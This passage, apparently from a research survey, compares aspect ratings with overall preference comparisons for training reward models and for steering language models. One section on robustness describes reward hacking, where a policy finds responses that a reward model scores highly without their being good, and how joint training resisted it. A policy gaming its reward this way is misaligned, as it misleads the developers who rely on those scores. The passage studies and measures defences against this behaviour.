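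*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gets closer to isolating the halo effect without such scores. Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, the correlations between the leftover differences in scores averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Much of the raw overlap therefore reflected real differences between essays.

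Sunkavalli also compared eleven of the judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. Everyone scored the same traits, and a single statistical model covered people and machines:

| Essays | Leftover correlations of model judges | Leftover correlations of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

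No model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved because the results depend heavily on the calculation. In a model fitted to the human scores alone, the same people had leftover correlations of only 0.00 to 0.26. An earlier comparison across different essays had also suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing that result.

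When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring aspects one at a time changed the raw scores considerably but preserved the ranking of the models. Separate calls may therefore matter more to a developer who needs scores for each aspect of a response than to one who only wants to rank models.

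Aspect scores can differ from one another and still measure the qualities they name poorly. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared model scores with human scores on three essay datasets. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached a weighted kappa of 0.60 on the dataset with a single overall score, 0.41 on the one with three traits and 0.32 on the one with six. The datasets also differ in their writers and scales, so the number of traits may not be the cause. On the datasets with several traits, the model did better when the prompt only named the traits than when it described them in full, so longer guidelines do not reliably help.

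### What an overall choice adds

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much an overall choice adds to aspect scores that people have already given. Wang and colleagues asked three to five raters to compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, and to explain their choice in writing.

Raters' choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, which leaves about 19% of the variance in choices unexplained. Some of this correlation may come from the procedure, since raters who had just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 would look inconsistent if they then chose the lower-scored one.

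Most of the information that overall preferences could add to helpfulness scores is in pairs where those scores are tied. Response 2 had the higher score in 39.3% of pairs, Response 1 had the higher score in 33.9%, and 26.8% were tied. Raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the ties, or about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the helpfulness scores differed but the overall preference was zero, so the overall preferences also lost some distinctions.

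That looks like clear evidence that a five-point scale is too coarse, but a "consistent" preference here only means that the average of the three closest votes did not round to zero. Suppose raters see no difference between two responses and, since they can't declare a tie, choose "slightly better" for one side at random:

- With three raters, all three agree 25% of the time. Otherwise the average is one-third of a point either way and rounds to zero.
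- With four raters, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and the team keeps those three.
- With five raters, at least three always agree, so every pair ends up with a preference.

Responses in HelpSteer2 had 3.41 raters on average. If the preference labels had similar numbers of raters, chance could account for a large part of the 45.5%. Many of the raters' choices on tied pairs may still reflect real differences, but the percentage alone can't show whether they do. The accuracy of reward models trained on these choices is a better test.

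The same selection makes the agreement figures hard to compare:

| Stage | Helpfulness scores | Overall choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early or unfiltered labels | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the three closest labels | 0.706 | – |
| After also removing large disagreements | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also removing pairs with an overall preference of zero | – | 0.878 |

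Agreement was higher for choices between responses (0.878) than for scores (0.791), but the choices were also filtered more strictly, so the gap may not mean that people find choosing easier than scoring. The last filtering step, which applied only to choices, removed the 22% of pairs where the votes nearly cancelled out. These were the pairs people found hardest to decide. The cutoff for large disagreements was also stricter for choices. The team allowed a spread of two points in both cases, which is half of the helpfulness scale but only a third of the range from −3 to 3 used for choices.

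Filtering can make an agreement figure misleading. With five coin-tossing raters per pair, the three that the team keeps always agree, so kappa would be 1 even though nobody can tell the responses apart.

The top row of the table is a fairer comparison and suggests the two tasks were about equally hard. But its figures are still not well matched, because the helpfulness figure comes from the initial collection, before the team clarified its guidelines.

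Overall choices favoured the second response no more than helpfulness scores did. Raters preferred Response 2 more often than Response 1 by 5.1 percentage points, and gave it the higher helpfulness score more often by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured whichever response they read last.

### What overall choices reward and what they miss

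In HelpSteer2, correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, which suggests that correctness dominates people's overall judgments. However, a correctness score can only reflect the errors that the rater notices. Suppose a confident, well-organised answer recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and the rater doesn't look it up. The rater gives the answer a 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, and prefers it to the other answer. Cases like this strengthen the correlation even though the rater has missed the answer's most important fault.

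Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual errors. They also had models write answers that varied in how assertive they sounded, and people noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones.

That second result is a problem for aspect ratings too, because the tone affected people's judgments of factual accuracy. Asking about correctness separately won't help much if raters still rely on their impression of the answer. Giving them a source to check the answer against should help more. Wu and colleagues, for example, had workers compare each sentence with Wikipedia passages.

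Yorke tested whether telling a model judge to put accuracy first changes its verdicts. Arena-Hard's usual instructions ask GPT-4.1 to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and errors. Yorke's alternative instructions were to favour the more accurate response even if the other was more helpful. Outcomes differed between the two sets of instructions on 26.9% of prompts, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average when Yorke reran each set unchanged. The judge may already have given accuracy most of the weight, which would make sense because the benchmark consists of coding and mathematics prompts. It may also have missed the same errors under both sets of instructions.

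Raters can see conciseness more easily than a factual error, but they may still ignore it in an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues found that their judges scored conciseness more distinctly than most other aspects, partly because they ignored it when choosing a winner. A developer who wants shorter answers could use the separate conciseness scores, since the verdicts don't reflect that preference.

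## Effects on the accuracy and robustness of reward models

Correlations only show how much two kinds of label overlap. To compare how much a reward model learns from each, researchers need both kinds for the same prompts and responses. After collecting HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had both, and they used them to train a series of reward models from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

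### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

They tested these models on the benchmark from *RewardBench* (2024), which has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. The Chat category compares good responses with bad ones, and Chat-Hard compares great responses with good ones. Safety compares refusing an unsafe request with complying, and Reasoning compares correct maths or code with incorrect versions. The overall score is the average of the accuracies in these four categories.

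| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five aspects | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
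| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The 93.7 model with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Wang and colleagues' reward model scored higher overall on RewardBench when it predicted only helpfulness (93.0) than when it predicted all five aspects (92.4). The five-aspect model had an advantage in this comparison because Wang and colleagues chose the weights for combining its outputs on RewardBench itself. They tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each aspect, over four million combinations in total, including one that put all the weight on helpfulness. The extra aspects therefore did not help overall, at least for picking the better response.

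On Chat-Hard, the five-aspect model did better, with 85.5 against 84.2. Separate scores could help there, because two fairly good responses may differ in only one respect. But the lead is only 1.3 points, which is about one standard error for an accuracy of 85% if Chat-Hard made up a quarter of the benchmark. The search for weights could also have produced some of the lead.

Chat-Hard is also a questionable guide because a reward model can gain many points on it without getting closer to human judgment. People decided the correct answers in three of its subsets, and GPT-4 decided them in the other three. The 94.1 model came within 2.2 points of a rival from the developer Skywork on the subsets that people labelled, but trailed it by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those that GPT-4 labelled. Wang and colleagues suspect that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

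A reward model trained on overall choices with the plain Bradley-Terry loss was 1.5 points less accurate than one trained on helpfulness scores. Most of that gap seems to come from ignoring how strongly raters preferred the winner. Using a scaled loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, raised accuracy to 92.7, 0.3 points below the model trained on helpfulness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them.

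The margin loss also uses the strength of preference, but it did no better than the plain loss. The reason may be how hard each loss pushes the two rewards apart. Let Δ be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and $m$ the strength of preference. The push is the slope of the loss:

$$\text{margin: } \sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \text{scaled: } m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

For a pair that raters marked "much better", $m = 3$. If the model already scores the chosen response 3 points higher, the gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.50 under the margin loss and 0.14 under the scaled loss. If the model scores the rejected response 3 points higher, the sizes are 1.00 and 2.86. The scaled loss therefore concentrates training on the model's serious mistakes. Wang and colleagues also expect rater error to affect it less, because raters make more mistakes about slight preferences,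 which the scaled loss gives less weight.

Ratings and choices were not compared under perfectly matched conditions. The models trained on choices made one pass over 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, because a second pass led to overfitting. The models trained on ratings made two passes over roughly 20,000 responses and needed three times the computing time. Choices therefore nearly equalled ratings with fewer responses. However, raters had scored five aspects before making each choice, which may have made the two kinds of label more alike than they would be in separate projects.

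### What overall choices add to ratings

The best results came from using both ratings and overall choices. Wang and colleagues first trained a model on helpfulness ratings and then continued training it on overall choices with the scaled loss, which raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. With the plain loss, the score fell to 92.7, and with the margin loss it stayed at 93.0.

Further training could have helped regardless of the labels, so the team repeated the second stage with comparisons derived from the helpfulness ratings. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the starting model. The overall choices therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack. For instance, they could distinguish between responses that had the same helpfulness score.

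This benefit depended on clean labels. When the team kept the 10% of pairs on which raters disagreed most, the final score was 92.7. When they also averaged all the raters' answers instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. In both cases, the model with overall choices added did worse than the one trained on helpfulness alone. Filtering therefore mattered more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

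The order of training also mattered. Training on overall choices first and helpfulness ratings second gave a score of 92.2, lower than training on either kind of label alone. The likely cause is that a Bradley-Terry model can give rewards as low as −35, so a model that starts from one makes very large errors when it first has to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

The team also used raters' written explanations of their choices to train a model that reads both responses, writes an explanation and then names the better one. It scored 88.1, while a version that only named the better response scored 90.0. The model may need more explanations or a more consistent format, since these were free-form and covered only about 6,600 tasks.

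Wang and colleagues made the last improvement, from 93.7 to 94.1, without new labels. They took the change in weights from the helpfulness model to the combined model and extended it further in the same direction. They chose how far to extend it after trying nearly thirty values.

Differences this small may not be meaningful. After learning that 42 of their roughly 10,000 training prompts partly matched RewardBench prompts, the team removed those prompts and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, which then scored 93.3. Either the overlap had helped a little or retraining alone can move the score by about 0.4 points, more than the 0.3-point gap between helpfulness ratings and scaled comparisons. For each setup, the team also tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench and reported the best score, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

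### Replacing a faulty overall score

UltraFeedback allows a related comparison because GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and four aspect scores. Hugging Face used the dataset to train the chatbot Zephyr 7B Beta with direct preference optimisation. In 2023, the data-labelling company Argilla examined Zephyr's training pairs and found responses that GPT-4 had criticised harshly but that had an overall score of 10, the highest possible. It identified about 2,000 problematic examples.

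Argilla then made new pairs from the average of the four aspect scores and trained its own model, Notus 7B, with the same method. Argilla reports that Notus did better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval and on LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests, and about equally well on MT-Bench, which uses two-part conversations.

Notus's switch from overall scores to aspect ratings also removed known errors, so its results alone can't show that aspect ratings produce better preference data. A false 10 does more damage than its share of the data suggests, because it nearly always makes that response the winner. If each of the 2,000 errors belongs to a different prompt, they affect about 3% of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts. Isolating the effect of aspect ratings would require comparing Notus with a model trained on corrected overall scores.

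Averaging aspect scores protects against some errors. If one of four aspect scores is wrongly 5 instead of 1, the average rises by only one point. But averaging four overall scores from GPT-4 would give the same protection, so this supports repeated judgments in general, not rating aspects in particular. The faulty scores may also partly explain why averaged aspects led on WebGPT in Cui and colleagues' test.

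In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues write that Zephyr's pairs already came from averaged aspect scores. If so, Notus would not have changed the rule. Argilla's account is more convincing because Argilla inspected the pairs. According to *preference datasets for dpo*, Argilla removed prompts from a later version of its data that UltraFeedback shared with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA results are therefore unreliable for models trained on the earlier data.

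Averaging also builds in a choice about what matters. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, turning UltraFeedback's four scores into a single winner means favouring one over the other. An equal average makes that choice without anyone having to justify it. Argilla's labelling software still offers an overall rating in its UltraFeedback task, alongside ratings for the four aspects.

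### Training one network on both

Wang and colleagues trained on ratings and comparisons one after the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at once. Their network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, $f(x,y)$. One output multiplies these by weights $w_S$ to get a single overall score, and another multiplies them by weights $w_M$ to get one score per aspect. Training minimises the sum of the two usual losses:

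$$L = -\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big) + \big\lVert w_M^\top f(x',y') - \mathbf{s}\big\rVert^2$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of aspect ratings for a response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. The comparisons and ratings can come from different datasets. After training, a developer can use the overall score, the average of the aspect scores, or both.

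Zhang and colleagues make two theoretical claims for this design. The first is that a high overall score guarantees a certain average aspect score. If $r_S$ is the overall score and $\bar r_M$ the average aspect score, then

$$\bar r_M(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

for constants $c$ and ε, provided that aspect scores tend to rise with overall preference. They use this to explain why the overall score works well even when a developer ignores the aspect scores.

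The theorem guarantees a minimum average aspect score that rises with the overall score, but a response with a higher overall score can still have a lower average. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and ε is 1. A response with an overall score of 6 must average at least 2 on the aspects, and one with an overall score of 4 must average at least 1. Their actual averages could be 2.1 and 3.5, which would reverse the order. The theorem also doesn't keep ε small. In the proof, ε becomes large if some combination of the network's features hardly differs between chosen and rejected responses, which is quite possible with thousands of features.

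The other claim is that, with enough data, joint training gives a smaller squared error on both kinds of score than separate training. Intuitively, both datasets provide information about the same network, so using them together gives more precise estimates of its parameters. The proof assumes that one set of network parameters is right for both tasks. With real raters, features that predict an overall choice may not be the best ones for predicting, say, complexity.

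The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. These are the RewardBench averages for two small open models, Gemma 2B from Google and Mistral 7B:

| Base model and data | Comparisons alone | Aspect ratings alone | Joint training, overall score | Joint training, average aspect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
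| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both outputs in every row of the table. But the jointly trained models also saw more data, so the table does not show that mixing two kinds of label is better than collecting more of one. Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using comparisons derived from UltraFeedback's own ratings. The score was 52.9 with comparisons alone, 50.0 with ratings alone and about 56 with both. This suggests that training on two forms of the same information can help, although none of these models did much better than guessing, which would score 50.

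Aspect ratings did much worse than comparisons with Gemma, which seems to contradict HelpSteer2-Preference. The aggregation rule could explain part of this, because a plain average of HelpSteer2's aspects counts verbosity and complexity as much as correctness. Zhang and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the prompt, using a gate like ArmoRM's, which they trained on the comparisons. With this change, a 7B model with the same base and datasets as the one in the bottom row scored 89.0 instead of 79.9. The model apparently already had most of the ability to rank responses, but equal weights had obscured it.

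The paper's claim that its 7B model outperforms a 70B one also rests on that score of 89.0. NVIDIA's earlier 70B model, trained on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, scored 88.8, so the lead is only 0.2 points, and the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 comparisons. More impressively, an 8B version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 over the same four categories using 20,000 rated samples, while ArmoRM used about 585,000.

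### Resistance to reward hacking

Even if a reward model is accurate on finished responses, a policy trained against it can find responses that score highly without being good, which is called reward hacking. Comparisons may encourage this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a Bradley-Terry model can learn to reward common features of winning responses, such as detail or a polite tone, even where they are irrelevant.

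Zhang and colleagues expected aspect ratings to help because a policy would have to do well on several qualities at once. To test this, they had Gemma 2B optimise its responses against different reward models and tracked scores from a separate "gold" reward model, used as a proxy for true quality. If the training reward rises while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the reward model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks its favourite. They increased $n$ from 1 to 405 and measured how far the selection moves the output from the policy's normal behaviour:

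$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This goes from 0 at $n = 1$ to about 5 at $n = 405$. The more responses to choose from, the more likely one of them exploits a flaw in the reward model.

In the hardest tests, the policy's prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. When Gemma 2B was also the base for the reward models, two existing defences each failed one of these tests. With GRM, which trains the reward model to generate text as well as score it, the gold score rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n. With ODIN, which separates length from quality, it rose modestly under best-of-n but fell under PPO. With joint training, the gold score rose steadily under both methods.

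Averaging the scores of two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for aspects, worked less well. It beat both defences but did worse than the comparison model alone under best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak aspect model, whose errors directly affect the average. In the jointly trained network, the overall score did about as well alone as when averaged with the aspect scores. The protection therefore seems to come from what the network learns during training, and a developer doesn't have to use the aspect scores as a reward.

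The team also controlled for extra data in the test with Gemma-based reward models and unfamiliar prompts by using only HelpSteer2 responses that were already in the comparison data. The jointly trained model was therefore trained on additional labels but no additional text, which makes this test the best evidence in the paper that the ratings themselves improve robustness.

The benefit may shrink with better base models. When the reward models used Mistral 7B, neither the plain comparison model nor GRM showed clear signs of hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave higher gold scores. The gold model is also a weakness because it is another 7B reward model trained on preference data. If it shares a bias with the model under test, the gold score rises while the policy exploits that bias. People would have to read the responses to rule this out.

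### Newer benchmarks and trained policies

The best HelpSteer2-Preference model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which leaves little room to separate good methods from better ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished and from real users. Most prompts come with four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, and the highest score in the paper is 84.1.

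Results on RewardBench 2 don't show whether ratings or comparisons work better, because the public models on its leaderboard differ in size, base model and data, and Malik and colleagues trained all their own reward models on comparisons. The results do show how much other choices, such as the starting model, can matter. With the same preference data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and one built on another post-trained version of the same underlying model scored 68.2. That gap is several times as large as the one between ratings and scaled comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, although the two gaps were measured on different benchmarks.

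Average scores can also hide large differences. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two sets of comparisons and got averages of 63.5 and 66.7. The model with the lower average was much better at spotting factual errors (74.3 against 62.9) and much worse at spotting responses that had drifted off topic (71.3 against 93.7). A developer comparing such models could easily mistake an effect of the prompts or responses for an effect of the labelling method.

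Malik and colleagues tested language models as judges in two formats, either showing the judge all four responses and asking for the best or having it rate each response separately from 1 to 10. The ratings often tied, so they gave partial credit for ties and reported whichever format suited each judge better. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which compares rubric-based judging methods on RewardBench 2, has judges choose among all four responses. Its results therefore concern how to guide a comparison and don't show whether rating each response separately would work better.

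A higher benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. On RewardBench 2, accuracy predicted best-of-n results well (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models) but predicted PPO results poorly. Nine reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on standard tests. Another scored 72.9 but came from a different model line than the policy it trained, and it raised that policy's average only from 54.1 to 54.5.

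Wang and colleagues trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as well, and there the labels seemed to matter more:

| Training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Direct preference optimisation on overall choices | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation on comparisons derived from helpfulness ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO with the 94.1 reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
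| PPO with NVIDIA's earlier 70B reward model | 38.2 | 49.3 |
| REINFORCE with the 94.1 reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Overall choices beat comparisons derived from ratings by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval and 5.1 on Arena-Hard. This supports collecting comparisons directly if the training method needs them. But converting ratings to comparisons discards ties and the size of the differences, which a regression model would have used, so the result doesn't show that ratings are worse in general.

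The two PPO runs are harder to interpret. The earlier reward model learned from HelpSteer2's aspect ratings, but it also started from an older version of Llama, and its policy had one round of training instead of two. The largest gain came from replacing PPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler training algorithm, which raised the Arena-Hard score from 58.6 to 85.0 with the same reward model.

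## Effects on steering a model's behaviour

A policy's Arena-Hard score describes one fixed balance of qualities. Users often want a different balance, which might mean a shorter explanation or a ruder character in a game. With separate aspect scores, a developer can change the weights in the reward before training the policy, or train a single policy that accepts target scores or weights along with each prompt.

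### Changing the weights before training

The reward in Fine-Grained RLHF is a weighted sum, and Wu and colleagues tried the simplest way to steer the model, which is to change a weight. They trained three policies for their question-answering task, varying the weight for relevance and keeping the weights for facts (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed.

| Relevance weight | Relevance score | Factuality score | Completeness score | Mean length |
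|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.6 |

The relevance and factuality scores are the shares of text segments that the reward models classified as free of errors. The completeness score is the third reward model's average output, which has no fixed scale.

Lowering the relevance weight alone made answers longer and more complete, with fewer factual errors but more irrelevant or repeated text. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalises background information, which the policy mostly takes from the Wikipedia passages it receives with the question. That information is usually true, so answers with less of it contain a larger share of errors.

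The reward formula is consistent with this. Suppose the policy adds a true but irrelevant sentence with two parts separated by a comma. The formula adds 0.5 because the sentence is true and subtracts the relevance weight once for each part. Leaving aside completeness and the penalty for drift, the net reward is −0.3 with a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 with 0.3 and +0.1 with 0.2. The extra sentence therefore increases the reward only at the lowest weight.

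Lowering the relevance model's weight further doesn't keep improving accuracy. When the team removed the relevance model, the factuality score on a separate set of questions fell from 0.825 to 0.771. The policy copied long stretches of the passages, and mean length rose from 101.8 to 179.3. Removing the factuality model instead led to short, direct answers, many of which were made up.

These scores come from the same reward models that trained the policies, so they could partly reflect reward hacking. Wu and colleagues checked for this by reading 30 examples themselves and found the expected pattern in 24.

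Each new balance between aspects requires another training run. This may suit a company that wants a terse medical assistant and a chattier tutor, but it doesn't help someone who wants just one answer to be shorter.

### Asking for a set of scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, let the user set the scores when writing the prompt. Their method uses no reinforcement learning and has four steps:

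1. Train a model to predict aspect ratings. The NVIDIA team used seven aspects from Open Assistant, including quality, toxicity, humour and creativity, and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9.
2. Use this model to rate the responses in other datasets, such as HH-RLHF, which has no aspect ratings of its own. Having one model rate everything also evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
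3. Fine-tune a new model to write each response, with the prompt and the response's scores as input.
4. Have the fine-tuned model write responses with quality set to 9, rate them with the prediction model, and fine-tune again using the scores they actually received.

With $v$ for the scores and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, the loss in step 3 is

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

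A model can be trained on separate ratings with ordinary next-token prediction by including them in the input as a line such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Poor responses are useful because they come with low quality scores, so the model learns what both a 2 and a 9 look like, and the user can then ask for a 9. Some users may want a low score on an aspect that developers normally maximise, or a high toxicity score for a villain in a game.

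For their main test, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 questions, and the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model's total was 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's. An open 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF reached 94.2%, although it started from a different base model. The test shows that SteerLM can produce good answers at one setting, but not whether its answers get funnier when the user raises humour from 3 to 9.

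Nothing in step 3 checks that a new response matches the requested scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in the HelpSteer2 paper and introduce SteerLM 2.0 to correct it. By Bayes' rule, the ideal policy for requested scores $a$ is

$$P(y \mid a,x) \propto P(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x,y)$$

where $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response without any request, and $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the response deserves the requested scores. Suppose a policy can write only two responses, which are equally likely at first, and that they have a 60% and a 20% chance of deserving those scores. The ideal policy would write them 75% and 25% of the time. SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains the policy to move towards such proportions.

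*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a policy trained with the original SteerLM method drifted far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, which usually means that the text reads unnaturally. But the paper used its own implementation, which differed from NVIDIA's in both the feedback and the training, so NVIDIA's version may not have this problem.

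### Asking for a direction

Some combinations of scores may be impossible to achieve. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking SteerLM to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Hardly any summary that short could be that helpful, so the model can't learn from its training data what to write.

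This group, which is not the one at NVIDIA, developed Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), in which the user states a tradeoff instead of a target. With helpfulness $r_1$ and verbosity $r_2$, the reward is

$$R = v_1 r_1 + v_2 r_2, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$$

The direction $(v_1, v_2)$ sets the weights on helpfulness and verbosity, and a negative $v_2$ favours brevity. Suppose a thorough summary scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 40. With the direction (1, 0), the thorough summary has the higher reward, 80 to 70. With (0.8, −0.6), the short one does, 32 to 22. Some response has the highest reward in any direction, so every direction can be satisfied.

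To score responses, the team trained Mistral 7B as a regression reward model with ten outputs: five for HelpSteer's aspects, four for UltraFeedback's aspects, and one for UltraFeedback's overall score. They averaged the four UltraFeedback aspects to score helpfulness. To train the policy on verbosity, they used the HelpSteer output, because UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings.

The team then trained the policy in four rounds. A round works like this:

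- Pick five random directions for each prompt, between (1, 0) and about (0.71, −0.71).
- Have the policy write 16 responses for each direction, with the direction stated in the instructions that precede the user's request.
- Keep the response with the highest reward for that direction.
- Fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model to write the kept responses, given the prompt and the direction.

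In the first round, the starting model had not been trained on directions, so the team used a SteerLM model to write 80 varied responses to each prompt and picked from those. No direction rewarded verbosity, because training for helpfulness tends to make responses longer anyway.

To measure the tradeoff, they tested ten directions on 2,000 held-out prompts and plotted average helpfulness against average verbosity. The ten points form a curve, along which users can choose between fuller and shorter answers. After one round, DPA already offered better combinations of the two scores than SteerLM, direct preference optimisation or the starting model, and each later round improved them further.

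However, the reward model used to plot this curve had also been used to select the training responses, which gives DPA a large advantage over the other methods. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with direct preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues think this may be because their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo have different preferences.

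A direction is also less exact than a target. The same direction could produce 50 words for one prompt and 500 for another, so a user who needs 100 words has to find the right setting by trial and error. A weighted sum can also skip reasonable compromises. For example, a third summary might score 74 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity. It beats the thorough summary only if the brevity weight is more than 0.6 times the helpfulness weight, and it beats the short one only if the brevity weight is less than 0.2 times the helpfulness weight. No direction satisfies both, so the policy would never learn to write that summary.

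A direction that traded helpfulness against correctness would also give users much less choice, because raters score those two aspects almost identically.

### Control without aspect labels

SteerLM and DPA both depend on aspect ratings. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, instead looked for separate preferences in overall comparisons. Let $f(x,y)$ be a model's internal representation of a prompt and response, as a list of numbers. For each comparison, take the difference between the chosen and the rejected response:

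$$d = f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)$$

A simple Bradley-Terry model learns one list of weights $w$ and predicts the choice from $w^\top d$. Luo and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the differences instead. This standard method finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction $w_k$ gives a separate reward:

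$$r_k(x,y) = w_k^\top f(x,y)$$

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that the leading direction follows the majority preference, while others specialise in different attributes. A developer can adapt the combination of directions to a particular user without further training. A large set of comparisons therefore contains more than one usable dimension, even though a single comparison doesn't record why a response won. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* supports this, since its reward model could infer from ten choices which aspect a simulated user cared about.

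But the method does not label the directions it produces. There are 2,048 or 4,096 of them, depending on the model, and Luo and colleagues did not examine each one by hand. They leave open whether the last hundred capture subtle preferences or mostly noise. To offer a verbosity setting, a developer would have to find the right direction, probably by checking candidates against responses of known verbosity. That should take far fewer labels than training a reward model on aspect ratings.

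The directions may not match human concepts either. They must be at right angles to each other, but qualities such as detail and correctness often go together, so one direction may mix several qualities. The analysis also ranks directions by how much responses differ along them, so a quality that people care about a great deal may rank low if it rarely varies.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, also reduce the need for labels, by asking a general-purpose language model to score the aspects. They give it the definition of an aspect, two existing responses and five similar examples with scores. The model explains its reasoning and scores both responses. Once the model has scored every aspect, a program picks the response whose scores are closest to the user's target.

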